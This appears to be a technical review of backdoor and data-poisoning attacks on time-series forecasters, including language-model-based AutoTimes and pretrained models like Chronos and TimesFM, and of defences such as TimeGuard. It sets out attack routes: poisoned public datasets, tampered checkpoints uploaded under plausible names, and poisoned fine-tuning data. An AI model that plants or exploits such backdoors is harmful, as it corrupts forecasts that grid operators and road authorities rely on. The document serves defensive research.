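Other forecasters start from a language model trained on text. AutoTimes, for example, can use GPT-2, OPT or LLaMA, and further training on time series teaches it to continue a series of readings. Chronos uses the architecture of the language model T5 but learns from time series.

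### Three points of entry

An attacker could poison a public dataset and wait for a developer to include it in a pretraining collection. How easy this is depends on the developer's sources. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) reports that Chronos was trained partly on the Monash archive, a public collection of over 30,000 series, while TimesFM 2.5 used internal Google collections with little public documentation. One poisoned dataset could also reach several models because developers reuse each other's collections. For instance, Timer-S1's training data include the Chronos collection.

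At the usual injection rates, an attack on PEMS04 alters up to about 310,000 readings, which would be about three millionths of a pretraining dataset of 100 billion points. Nobody has tested whether a forecaster would still learn the backdoor from so small a share of its training data.

A theorem by Nguyen and colleagues suggests what the answer might depend on. It treats the forecaster as a kernel regressor, which averages the futures that followed similar histories. For a triggered history $x$, the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target is at most

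$$\frac{N_{\text{bg}}\,M\,\varepsilon}{N_p\,e^{-\gamma\sigma_p^2}}+L_T\,\sigma_p.$$

Here $N_{\text{bg}}$ and $N_p$ are the numbers of clean and poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ is the similarity between $x$ and the closest clean history, and $M$ is the largest distance between a clean future and the target. The typical distance between $x$ and the poisoned histories is $\sigma_p$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity decreases with distance, and $L_T$ sets how fast the target changes with the history.

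If the clean data grow a thousandfold and the poisoned data do not, the first term grows a thousandfold unless $\varepsilon$ falls. But similarity at distance $d$ is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, so $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of a thousand when $\gamma d^2$ rises by only 6.9. A distinctive trigger could therefore still work in a huge collection. Under the theorem, a faint trigger is less certain to work, because it probably resembles some clean history among billions. This argument is only a rough guide for neural networks, which are not kernel regressors.

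Chronos-2's developers used only synthetic data to teach it how variables relate to one another, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. An attacker who poisoned a public traffic dataset might teach the model to respond to a trigger within one series. But to make a trigger in one series change the forecast for another, the attacker would probably have to tamper with the program that generates the synthetic data.

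An attacker who targets a **published checkpoint** has much more control. They could download a clean model, continue training it on triggered examples, and upload the result under a plausible name. They could also break into the developer's account and replace the original file. Either way, they run the training, so they could use methods such as BadTime's three-part loss and test the backdoor before releasing it. To preserve accuracy on clean inputs, they could train the altered model to reproduce the original's forecasts on any series they have. Many of these networks are small, so the training should take little compute.

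The attacker doesn't know the victim's data, so the trigger has to work on series with unfamiliar units, sampling intervals and daily patterns. The backdoor may also have to survive fine-tuning on the victim's clean data.

Poisoning the **fine-tuning data** is closest to the published attacks. Liu and colleagues assume that an organisation trains a private model on public or purchased data that someone has already poisoned, and the same could happen when it fine-tunes a pretrained model. In that case, the attacker knows the domain and needs to poison only one dataset. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) compares zero-shot use with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and with LoRA, which trains only a few. Whether LoRA makes a backdoor harder to plant is an open question. Zero-shot users do no fine-tuning and so avoid this risk, but they remain exposed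 to a poisoned checkpoint or pretraining collection.

### How rescaling changes a small trigger

A pretrained model has to handle data in different units, such as vehicles, megawatts and euros, so it typically rescales each history window before processing it. One common method subtracts the window's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The trigger's size after rescaling therefore depends on the other readings in the window.

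The table shows the size of the earlier trigger (+10, −15, +12, −7 vehicles) after rescaling in two windows of twelve readings. The last clean reading is 200.

| Eight readings before the trigger | Standard deviation of the full window | Trigger after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 198, 202, 198, 202, 198, 202, 200, 200 | 6.7 | +1.49, −2.23, +1.79, −1.04 |
| 60, 80, 100, 120, 140, 160, 180, 200 | 50.3 | +0.20, −0.30, +0.24, −0.14 |

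After rescaling, the same four false readings are more than seven times as large in the steady window as in the rising one. They also shrink the ordinary variation in the steady window to about a quarter of its usual rescaled size, because the eight clean readings there have a standard deviation of only 1.7.

The model converts its forecast back to the original units, so the false surge varies too. If the backdoor adds 0.4 to the rescaled forecast, the surge is about 3 vehicles in the steady window and 20 in the rising one. This makes it hard for an attacker to aim for an exact number of vehicles. But it could help someone who poisons a checkpoint, because the surge adapts to whatever units the victim uses.

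Longer windows make the trigger's size more predictable. A window of 512 five-minute readings covers about 43 hours, so it always includes both busy and quiet periods. If its standard deviation is about 100 vehicles, the trigger becomes small at any time of day, roughly +0.10, −0.15, +0.12, −0.07.

### Tokens, patches and separate series

Chronos next sorts the rescaled values into a fixed number of bins and treats each bin as a token, much as a language model treats words. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and the trigger has the small rescaled values from the long window. If the last clean reading is at 0.03, the trigger readings fall +1, −2, +1 and −1 bins away from it. If the last clean reading is at 0.09, they fall +1, −1, +2 and 0 bins away. The same trigger therefore produces different token sequences, and the attacker would need enough examples to train the model on all the common ones.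 With much wider bins, the trigger could disappear.

Tokens also change the effect of a half-learned backdoor. An ordinary forecaster may produce a surge of half the intended height. Chronos predicts probabilities for the next token and draws many possible futures from them, so a half-learned backdoor could produce the full surge in half of those futures and none in the rest. If the user takes the median, the surge might appear suddenly once more than half the futures contain it, much as a classifier switches labels.

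TimesFM and Moirai split the history into patches of several consecutive readings. If the patches line up with the end of the history, a trigger in the last four readings always occupies the same place in the last patch, which should make it easier to learn. A trigger fragment in the middle of the history, as in BadTime, moves through the patches as new readings arrive. Moirai adapts its patch size to the sampling frequency, so a trigger learned on hourly data may be divided differently in five-minute data.

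Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* that patch size and training objective affect a model's basic behaviour, including how strongly it pulls forecasts towards the mean. A strong pull might also flatten the attacker's surge.

*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that the original Chronos forecasts each series separately. A trigger in one sensor's series therefore cannot affect the forecast for another, as with PatchTST. But the attacker does not need to know how many series the victim has or how they are related, and other series cannot weaken the trigger's effect. Moirai and Chronos-2 can combine several series, so in principle a trigger in one series could affect the forecasts for others.

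Zero-shot use also has mixed effects for the attacker. It helps because the user doesn't retrain the model on clean data, and retraining might have weakened the backdoor. But it also means the trigger has to work on series unlike those the attacker used. According to *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity*, most of Chronos's training series have hourly or longer intervals, so a backdoor learned from them might not work on five-minute traffic data. Even if it did, a seven-step pattern would last seven hours in hourly data and 35 minutes in the traffic data.

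### A language model trained on poisoned traffic data

Nguyen and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on forecasters built from language models. They poisoned PEMS03 with BackTime and used it to train three versions of AutoTimes, based on GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. They then repeated the training with their defence, TimeGuard, which tries to train only on readings that look trustworthy. The table compares the results with those for four ordinary forecasters.

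| Forecaster | Clean error, no defence | Target error, no defence | Target error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTimes, GPT-2 | 21.0 | 6.2 | 32.0 |
| AutoTimes, OPT-1.3B | 20.9 | 6.2 | 33.9 |
| AutoTimes, LLaMA-7B | 21.0 | 6.0 | 32.8 |
| FEDformer | 16.1 | 10.8 | 41.2 |
| SimpleTM | 17.3 | 9.1 | 36.6 |
| TimesNet | 19.5 | 22.7 | 40.1 |
| SOFTS | 16.2 | 3.2 | 33.3 |

The undefended language models learned the backdoor well. Their forecasts were off by about 6 vehicles from the attacker's pattern, compared with 21 from real traffic. The TimeGuard defense raised the GPT-2 version's target error 5.14-fold and its clean error by 3.8%. For the other two versions, it raised target error about 5.5-fold and clean error by less than 2%.

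The test does not include an unpoisoned AutoTimes, but the errors of 32 to 34 under defense are within the range that Lin and colleagues found for unpoisoned models on the same dataset and pattern. If an unpoisoned AutoTimes would have a similar error, the backdoor reduced the forecast's distance from the pattern by about 80%.

GPT-2 and OPT probably also learned the backdoor from a fixed random trigger, although their undefended target errors of 19.3 and 22.9 vehicles, taken alone, make that attack look weaker. Under TimeGuard, the errors rose to 216 and 221, which suggests that the random trigger greatly distorts an ordinary forecast. An undefended model would therefore be unlikely to come so close to the target pattern without having learned the backdoor.

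It is less clear whether pretraining on text made any difference. The results were nearly the same for all three language models, despite their different sizes. SOFTS, which has no language model, followed the pattern even more closely. A direct test would be to train the same AutoTimes network from random weights and compare it with the pretrained version.

The attack also used only one of the three entry points, poisoning the traffic data used to train clean language models to forecast. Nguyen and colleagues describe the LLaMA version as a large-scale foundation model for forecasting, but the result does not show how TimesFM or Chronos would respond to poisoned fine-tuning data, or whether a backdoor would carry over to a new dataset. It does weaken one reason the GridTroj team had for leaving out language models, which was doubt about whether controllable backdoors were feasible in them.

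### Test-time attacks on pretrained forecasters

Attacks that leave the model unchanged are better documented. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of six pretrained models, using the official checkpoints and 128 past readings from each of eight datasets. One attack, PGD, uses the model's gradients to find harmful changes. Another, SimBA, needs only queries to the model and keeps random changes that increase the error.

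The table shows the relative increase in error for two of the datasets, averaged over several attack strengths. A value of 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | PGD, Seattle traffic | PGD, electricity | SimBA, Seattle traffic | SimBA, electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 27.45 | 27.25 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Time-MoE | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| UniTS | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Moirai | 1.61 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
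| Chronos | – | – | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | – | 0.84 | 0.53 |

TimesFM was by far the most fragile model when the attacker had access to its gradients, but much less fragile when the attacker could only query it. Because its weights are public, a gradient-based attack is realistic for anyone who can also tamper with the victim's data feed.

The attacks changed between a quarter and all of the readings, although Zhang and colleagues call the perturbations minimal. The limit on the size of the changes is hard to interpret. The paper sets it at 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the input, which would allow changes of at least 2,500 vehicles for a sensor with a standard deviation of 100. The experiments presumably used either rescaled data or the standard deviation in place of the variance. Even then, the changes would be larger than BackTime's, which alter four readings by at most 0.2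 standard deviations.

The most useful finding for backdoors is that the most recent readings, where BackTime and TDBA put their triggers, had the strongest influence on the forecast. Zhang and colleagues also steered forecasts towards chosen shapes, and found it easier to scale or shift a whole forecast than to change a few steps. A backdoor attacker who wants a short surge may face the same difficulty, but can train the model to overcome it.

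The attacks did more damage when the history was longer. With half the readings falsified, lengthening the history from 128 to 512 readings increased the error more than sevenfold. The number of false readings also rose from 64 to 256, so the comparison does not show that a fixed four-step trigger would have more effect in a longer window.

Some of the protection shown in the table would probably not extend to backdoors. Chronos and TabPFN-TS convert their inputs to discrete values, which makes gradients hard to compute, and the routing between sub-networks in Time-MoE may also disrupt gradients. But an attacker who plants a fixed trigger doesn't need gradients with respect to the input. Ordinary training on poisoned examples adjusts the weights, and the attacker could design the trigger on a different model.

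### Backdoors in pretrained classifiers

A backdoor planted in a pretrained time-series classifier can survive when others adapt the model to new tasks. Xiang and colleagues show this with BackTransfer, an attack that adds triangular waves to training series and changes their labels.

*TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who cannot access a classifier's original training data, much like someone who wants to alter a downloaded forecaster. The attacker's main difficulty is keeping the classifier accurate on clean inputs while teaching it to respond to the trigger.

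Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* that someone who attacks a pretrained graph model does not know what classes its eventual users will need, so it is hard to make a trigger produce a particular wrong answer.

An attacker who backdoors a pretrained model should find it easier to choose the target output in advance for forecasting than for classification. A new classification task usually has new labels, so the user replaces the part of the network that produces them. A pretrained forecaster produces future values for every user, and a zero-shot user keeps the whole network. The attacker could therefore choose a surge as the target without knowing whether the model will forecast traffic, electricity demand or prices.

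## Which defences work on forecasting models

Researchers have developed many ways to find or remove backdoors in image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues adapted thirteen of them to forecasting and tested them against BackTime and simpler attacks. Most had almost no effect, and the few that weakened the backdoor needed data that the defender knew to be clean. Their paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also introduces TimeGuard, a defence built for forecasting.

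The tests use the PEMS03, Weather and ETTm1 datasets. The forecasters are FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM, a lightweight model that combines information across variables. Each model predicts 12 steps from the previous 12, and the attacker poisons the usual 3% of timestamps and 30% of variables.

### Ten defences that change the data or the model

Three of the defences, Spectral, TED and TED++, discard suspicious windows before the final training run. They identify these windows by their unusual internal representations in a trained network. The defences normally compare images within a class, so Nguyen and colleagues grouped the windows into clusters and used the clusters as classes.

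Three more defences act during training. ABL looks for the examples a model learns fastest, on the theory that a trigger is an easy shortcut, and then makes the model unlearn them. ESTI also sorts examples by their training loss. In PDB, the defender plants a second, harmless backdoor.

The last four defences repair a trained model. Fine-tuning continues training on clean windows, here 5% of the training set. Fine-pruning removes the units that clean inputs rarely activate, then fine-tunes the model. NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model and uses it to guide the training of another. IMS searches for input changes that act like a trigger and switches off the parts of the network that respond to them.

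The table shows the results under BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over the three forecasters. A good defence raises the target error without changing the clean error.

| Defence | Acts | Needs clean data | Clean error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 17.61 | 14.20 |
| Spectral | Before training | No | 18.67 | 15.25 |
| TED | Before training | Yes | 18.61 | 13.95 |
| TED++ | Before training | Yes | 18.57 | 14.54 |
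| ABL | During training | No | 18.76 | 14.48 |
| ESTI | During training | Yes | 19.22 | 15.90 |
| PDB | During training | Yes | 18.97 | 22.40 |
| Fine-tuning | After training | Yes | 18.93 | 18.20 |
| Fine-pruning | After training | Yes | 18.69 | 19.74 |
| NAD | After training | Yes | 18.58 | 18.16 |
| IMS | After training | Yes | 18.42 | 14.35 |
| TimeGuard | During training | No | 18.05 | 39.30 |

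Six of the ten older defences changed the target error by less than two vehicles. PDB did best, with a target error of 22.40, but that is still well below the 28.63 to 39.86 that Lin and colleagues measured for unpoisoned models on this dataset and pattern.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave PDB the true length of the attacker's trigger, which a real defender would not know. PDB marks every input with a defensive trigger, trains the model to shift its forecast by a small amount whenever the mark is present, and subtracts the shift afterwards. The mark covers a span of readings in all variables, and its length was set from the length of the attacker's trigger. They note that PDB does much worse without this knowledge. Perhaps the mark works mainly by disturbing the readings that hold the attacker's trigger.

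### Why judging whole windows fails

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. The first is that the attacker alters only some of the variables, while most of the defences score each window as a whole. On PEMS03, 107 sensors carry the trigger and 251 do not. If each poisoned sensor had a suspicion score of 1 and each clean one a score of 0, the window's average would be only 0.3, which ordinary variation could easily hide. IMS has a similar problem because it searches for a trigger in all variables at once and finds a blurred one.

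This explanation is plausible, but the paper never tests the filters with every variable poisoned. If the filters still failed in that case, dilution could not be the main cause. Overlapping edits are another possible cause. If the edits reach nearly every window, discarding a few suspicious windows leaves many poisoned ones in the data.

The second reason concerns ABL and ESTI, which rely on poisoned examples having unusual losses early in training. For FEDformer on the Weather data, the losses of poisoned and clean windows became almost the same within a few epochs. A forecaster can approximate a smooth false surge in much the same way as a real one, so the false surge doesn't stand out as a shortcut. Many windows also contain only part of an edit, which makes the losses even harder to tell apart.

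### Detectors that run with each forecast

The remaining three defences leave the model as it is and try to detect triggered inputs as they arrive. STRIP mixes the input with clean windows and flags it if the forecasts vary too little. TeCo corrupts the input by adding noise or by blanking out, shuffling or smoothing readings, and flags it if some kinds of corruption change the forecast much more than others. IBD-PSC rescales some of the model's parameters and flags inputs whose forecasts barely change.

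Against the BackTime attack on the PEMS03 dataset, the three detectors had areas under the ROC curve of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.49, no better than guessing. TeCo had the highest average across all three datasets and the two main attacks, but it was only 0.55.

Some of these averages hide strong signals in opposite directions. On Weather with SimpleTM and a fixed random trigger, IBD-PSC scored 0.047 because it almost always ranked clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.953. But with TimesNet it scored 0.573 on the same task, so a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to reverse the ranking.

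Nguyen and colleagues also consider the detectors too slow for real-time use. STRIP took 278 seconds to process 200 inputs, while forecasting without it took 2.5 seconds. But 1.4 seconds per input hardly matters for a traffic forecast that changes every five minutes, so the detectors' poor accuracy is a bigger obstacle than their speed.

### How TimeGuard chooses what to learn from

TimeGuard makes a separate decision for each window of each variable. On PEMS03, this gives about 15,700 × 358, or 5.6 million, units. The defence keeps a pool of units that it trusts and trains the forecaster only on those:

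$$L=\frac{1}{\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}}\sum_{t,c}m_{t,c}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(H_t)_c,\,F_{t,c}\big).$$

Here $m_{t,c}$ is 1 if the pool contains the window at time $t$ for variable $c$, and 0 otherwise. If a window looks suspicious at sensor A, the model can still learn from sensor B's future values in the same window. The input $H_t$ always contains all the variables, including A's false readings, but the model isn't trained to predict the false surge that follows them at A.

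TimeGuard starts with a small pool of windows that pass two filters. For the first filter, it trains a second network for ten epochs to reconstruct the history from the future, and keeps the 20% of each variable's windows with the lowest reconstruction error. Poisoned windows are expected to have higher error because the attacker designed the trigger to lead to the pattern, but nothing makes the trigger predictable from the pattern. This is doubtful when the trigger is fixed, because the same four offsets precede every copy of the pattern, which should make them easy to reconstruct.

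The second filter relies on the unusually close resemblance between poisoned windows. The distance between two windows $x$ and $y$ of the same variable is

$$d(x,y)=1-r_w(x,y),\qquad w_\tau=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\tau-12)^2}{2\cdot 2^2}\right),$$

where $r_w$ is a correlation in which step $\tau$ has weight $w_\tau$. The 24 steps run from 0 to 23, and the forecast begins at step 12. TimeGuard averages each window's distance to its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours and keeps the 20% of windows with the largest averages. It trusts only the windows that pass both filters. If the filters were unrelated, that would be about 4% of the data.

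After training for ten epochs on this pool, TimeGuard enlarges it from 20% to 50% of each variable's windows over the next 90 epochs. To reach 30%, for example, it first picks the 45% of windows that least resemble their neighbours among the untrusted ones, then keeps the two thirds of these with the lowest loss. Choosing by low loss alone would tend to select false surges that the model has begun to learn, but the first step excludes many of them.

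The weights $w_\tau$ suit BackTime well because 99% of their total falls on steps 8 to 18, the eleven steps that BackTime rewrites when its trigger sits just before the forecast. If TDBA delayed the pattern by five steps, the pattern would get only about 1% of the weight in that window. TimeGuard might still catch TDBA, because the trigger would get 39% and the pattern would fall nearer the middle of windows that start later. Nguyen and colleagues discuss TDBA but do not test it.

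### Which parts do the work

Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of TimeGuard and repeated the test on PEMS03.

| Version | Clean error, BackTime | Target error, BackTime | Target error, random trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full defence | 18.05 | 39.30 | 104.7 |
| Judging whole windows | 19.07 | 14.93 | 16.1 |
| Without the backward filter | 18.61 | 39.61 | 104.4 |
| Without the first distance filter | 18.42 | 38.35 | 104.5 |
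| Without both starting filters | 18.27 | 38.56 | 91.8 |
| Growing the pool by loss alone | 20.08 | 22.92 | 76.4 |

The defence needs to judge each variable separately and to apply the distance rule when the pool is later expanded. Against BackTime, it works almost as well without the two starting filters, although the paper calls them critical. The backward network therefore seems to add complexity for little benefit.

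The average of 76.4 in the last row is misleading because it is high only due to SimpleTM's target error of 194.0. FEDformer and TimesNet had target errors of 15.8 and 19.5, close to their values with no defence, so growing the pool by loss alone failed on two of the three models.

### Where TimeGuard is weaker

On ETTm1, TimeGuard's advantage almost disappears. Under the BackTime attack, it raised the target error from 0.805 to 1.443, while PDB raised it to 1.422. TimeGuard's clean error also rose by 14%, compared with 2.5% on PEMS03, so the paper's claim that this increase stays within 5% does not hold on every dataset.

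TimeGuard can also help when the attacker poisons all the variables. In a test of this on PEMS03, it raised the average target error from 12.97 to 25.34. But SimpleTM's error reached only 13.94, up from 5.82 with no defence, so its triggered forecasts stayed close to the attacker's pattern.

The published effectiveness score overstates how well TimeGuard worked against BadTime. The paper gives TimeGuard 0.847 and PDB 0.715, but TimeGuard's scores for the three models are identical to those in the test of another attack, FreqBack-TSF, and do not follow from the errors listed for BadTime. Recalculating them from those errors gives an average of about 0.73, close to PDB's score. The two defences also had nearly the same target error, 38.1 for TimeGuard and 37.9 for PDB, though TimeGuard's clean error was lower, at 19.3 against 21.7.

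Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of TimeGuard. If the attacker's trigger and pattern look like common normal behaviour, such as a steady rise in traffic, TimeGuard must either discard many good windows or keep the poisoned ones.

TimeGuard was also tested against an attacker who knows how it works. This version of BackTime trains its triggers so that the pattern does lead back to them, and penalises similarity between poisoned windows. The changes barely weakened the attack on undefended models, where the target error rose from 14.20 to 15.34. With TimeGuard in place, the target error fell from 39.30 under ordinary BackTime to 30.58 under the adapted version. SimpleTM was affected most, with its target error falling from 36.6 to 22.4.

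Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a worst case, but the attacker still uses a single pattern in a single position. An attacker who varied the shape or timing of the false surge would challenge the distance rule more directly. Such an attack might also be harder for the model to learn, so it isn't clear whether the attacker or the defender would gain.

TimeGuard increased training time on PEMS03 by 58%, from about 36 to 56 minutes, but it does not slow down forecasting. On a traffic dataset with 2,352 variables, training took 3.5 times as long as usual. TimeGuard also increased forecasting error on clean PEMS03 data. The average increase was only 1.8%, but FEDformer's error rose by 6.5%, above the paper's stated maximum of 3.5%.

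### What the effectiveness score rewards

To combine clean and target error in one number, Nguyen and colleagues propose the Forecasting Defense Effectiveness Rating, or FDER. With $C_0$ and $P_0$ for the clean and target errors of the undefended model, and $C$ and $P$ for those of the defended one,

$$\mathrm{FDER}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{P_0}{P}\right)-\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{C_0}{C}\right)+1\right].$$

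For TimeGuard under BackTime on PEMS03, the first term is $1-14.20/39.30=0.639$ and the second is $1-17.61/18.05=0.024$, so the score is $(0.639-0.024+1)/2=0.81$. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, so Spectral's 0.54 is a very small improvement over no defence.

The score penalises defences that make all forecasts worse, which avoids the "false wins" described earlier. But it doesn't measure whether triggered forecasts return to the truth. It rises as they move away from the attacker's pattern in any direction. If a defended model's triggered forecasts were all 1,000 vehicles away from the pattern and its other forecasts were normal, the defence would score 0.99. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, unpoisoned models were on average 35.62 vehicles from the pattern, so a perfect defence, which would restore exactly this distance without reducing clean accuracy, would score only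 about 0.80.

The score also depends on how well the attack worked to begin with. FEDformer and TimesNet ended about equally far from the pattern under TimeGuard, but FEDformer scored 0.85 and TimesNet 0.70 because the attack had worked much better on FEDformer.

The most puzzling result is for the random trigger, where TimeGuard got its highest PEMS03 score, 0.87. It raised the target error from 17.8 to 104.7, far above that of an ordinary unpoisoned forecast. The defended models may produce wildly inaccurate forecasts when the trigger is present.

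A second possibility is that the models work normally but the trigger gives them misleading input. BackTime adds its trigger to the last clean reading, but the poisoning formula in the TimeGuard paper replaces the readings with the trigger's own values. If the random attack wrote the same few small numbers at every time of day, the input would look like a collapse in traffic. A normal forecaster would then predict low traffic, far below a target pattern that starts from the true level. The results for SegRNN, TimeMixer and two versions of AutoTimes fit this explanation, since all four ended between 205 and 221 vehicles from the pattern under TimeGuard. Such different models would be unlikely to fail independently by almost the same amount. TimesNet fits less well, since its error was only 39.9.

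The paper doesn't report the defended model's error against the true future on triggered inputs, or how far an unpoisoned model's forecasts are from the attacker's target pattern on the same inputs. These two measurements could settle the matter. The paper does plot some of FEDformer's forecasts under BackTime, and in these plots TimeGuard brings the triggered forecast part of the way back to the real trend. A complete return may be impossible, because the trigger has overwritten the four most recent readings and the model has to forecast without them.

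### A score with an unattacked model as its goal

Xiang and colleagues use a different measure, the removal rate, to test defences against BadTime:

$$\text{removal rate}=\frac{P-P_0}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_0}.$$

The new term, $P_{\text{clean}}$, is the distance between an unattacked model's forecasts and the attacker's pattern. The rate is 0% if the backdoor is intact and 100% if the defended model's forecasts are as far from the pattern as the unattacked model's. Wild forecasts would give a rate well above 100%, which would alert the reader to a problem. But like FDER, the rate measures only distance from the pattern, so a model could reach 100% with forecasts that are wrong in some new way.

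The distances that Lin and colleagues measured for unpoisoned models allow only rough estimates of removal rates for the BackTime tests, because one of the three models differs and the unpoisoned models received histories without a trigger.

| Dataset | No defence | PDB | TimeGuard | Unpoisoned models | Removal, PDB | Removal, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 14.20 | 22.40 | 39.30 | 35.62 | 38% | 117% |
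| Weather | 15.91 | 56.44 | 66.53 | 94.43 | 52% | 64% |
| ETTm1 | 0.805 | 1.422 | 1.443 | 2.58 | 35% | 36% |

On this measure, TimeGuard removes the backdoor on PEMS03 but leaves much of it in place on the other two datasets. FDER, however, is higher for Weather (0.87) than for PEMS03 (0.81). The attack had shifted the Weather forecasts much further, so even a large relative improvement leaves them far from normal behaviour.

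### Repairing a model that someone else trained

The victim of a BadTime attack receives a model that is already trained, so defences that act before or during training come too late. The victim does still have the original clean data. Xiang and colleagues used between 5% and 50% of this data to test three repairs on a backdoored TimesNet that forecasts 96 steps ahead. Pruning removed the 90% of channels in the model's last block that clean inputs activate least. Fine-tuning retrained all parameters for ten epochs, and fine-pruning did both. The table shows removal rates averaged over three random samples of the data.

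| Dataset | Defence | 5% of data | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Pruning | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| | Fine-tuning | 52% | 65% | 81% | 89% |
| | Fine-pruning | 68% | 75% | 87% | 96% |
| ETTm1 | Pruning | 28% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| | Fine-tuning | 18% | 29% | 57% | 86% |
| | Fine-pruning | 54% | 69% | 81% | 98% |
| Weather | Pruning | 13% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Fine-tuning | 20% | 34% | 66% | 95% |
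| | Fine-pruning | 21% | 30% | 48% | 62% |

Pruning relies on the backdoor sitting in parts of the network that clean inputs don't use, like the separate note detector that Gu and colleagues imagined for road signs. BadTime builds its trigger from real stretches of data, and Xiang and colleagues argue that the trigger therefore passes through the same channels as ordinary readings. The test may also have pruned the wrong block. Clean error stayed within 0.05 of the unattacked model's even after the victim removed nine tenths of the last block's channels, so that block may contribute little to any forecast, with or without a trigger.

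Fine-tuning works if the victim uses enough data. Xiang and colleagues object that a victim who retrains on half the data has redone much of the work they paid someone else to do. At the reported training speeds, however, ten epochs on half the data would take only about 30 seconds for ETTh1 and about 12 minutes for Electricity. The objection is stronger for very large models.

These results also suggest that the TimeGuard paper tested the older defences under hard conditions, since fine-tuning had only 5% of the data. By the rough estimate above, fine-tuning removed about 19% of BackTime's backdoor on PEMS03, close to its results against BadTime on ETTm1 and Weather with the same share of data. Nobody has reported whether fine-tuning on 50% of the data would remove BackTime's backdoor as thoroughly as it removed BadTime's.

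The victim also can't easily tell when to stop repairing the model, because all three repairs left clean error almost unchanged, whether they removed 12% of the backdoor or 98%. Measuring the removal rate requires the trigger, the target pattern and an unattacked model, and a victim who had an unattacked model wouldn't need to repair the attacked one.

### Matching the defence to the victim

A road authority that trains its own model on a downloaded file can use TimeGuard, which requires control over the training but no clean data. Fine-tuning suits the authority less well because it does require clean data. If the authority's only data come from the suspicious file, it must first find a part that nobody has altered. Readings collected from its own sensors after the download might also work.

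By contrast, a utility that outsourced its training already has the clean data that fine-tuning requires, and it can use all of it. It cannot apply TimeGuard without retraining the model, and if it retrained on its own clean data, it would not need TimeGuard.

Users who download a pretrained forecaster and run it without further training have the fewest defences. TimeGuard has worked on language models while they learned from poisoned traffic data, but it works only during training. These users are limited to detectors that check each input as it arrives, including anomaly detectors that look only at the readings. Fine-tuning the model on their own data might weaken a backdoor, but nobody seems to have tested this on a pretrained forecaster.

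## How far the published results can be compared

The four attacks rest on different assumptions about the attacker, and researchers tested them on different tasks.

| | BackTime | TDBA | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Attacker edits the file | Attacker edits the file | Victim supplies the file, attacker alters single windows | Attacker edits the data |
| Training run | Victim | Victim | Attacker | Attacker, in the published method |
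| Trigger | Last 4 steps of the target variables | Last 4 steps of the target variables | 14 steps in each of two variables, at fitted lags | Several places in the history, usually one per day |
| False pattern | First 7 steps | 7 steps, with a chosen start for each variable | First 52 of 96 steps | The hours that raise costs most |
| Horizon | 12 steps | 12 steps | 96 to 720 steps | 96 steps |
| Victim models | TimesNet, FEDformer, Autoformer | TimesNet, FEDformer, Autoformer | Autoformer, Mamba, TimesNet, iTransformer, TSMixer, TimeMixer | Mainly PatchTST |

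Only BackTime and TDBA share a horizon, a set of victim models and a view of what the attacker controls.

### Access to the training and to the live readings

The attacks also differ in how much access they need to the training and, later, to the live feed. BackTime needs little access during training, since its attacker only has to publish a poisoned file, but using the backdoor on PEMS03 requires falsifying 428 readings at 107 sensors within twenty minutes. BadTime's attacker has to run the whole training but afterwards falsifies only 28 readings in two variables. GridTroj needs a lot of access at both stages, because its attacker trains the forecaster and, for a three-day history, writes triggers into three variables on each day.

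Nguyen and colleagues object that BadTime assumes unrealistic control over all the input variables, which usually come from many separate sources. The objection holds for the training stage, but once the model is in service, Xiang and colleagues allow the attacker to change only the variables that carry the trigger. The objection therefore applies better to BackTime, with its 107 sensors. How much it matters depends on how the data travel. Someone who breaks into the server that collects all the readings can change 107 sensors about as easily as two, but someone who tampers with roadside equipment cannot.

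Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also create the trigger physically, by controlling the traffic at intersections. This seems far-fetched for the triggers they tested. The attacker would have to hold back and release real cars at dozens of places so that each five-minute count was a few vehicles too high or too low, in the right order. Liu and colleagues also mention manipulating the forecasting model directly to produce false congestion, but an attacker who can do that would not need a trigger.

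A supplier who both trains the model and runs the forecasting service also has no need for a backdoor, because it could send the customer a false forecast directly. A backdoor is useful to a dishonest supplier only if the customer runs the model, as BadTime's victim does.

### Would false readings be enough?

An attacker who can write to the live feed might not need a backdoor. False readings also mislead a forecaster trained on clean data, as Zhang's simulated traffic jam showed.

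A backdoor can let the attacker make a smaller change, choose the shape of the forecast and prepare everything in advance. How far it offers these advantages depends on the attack.

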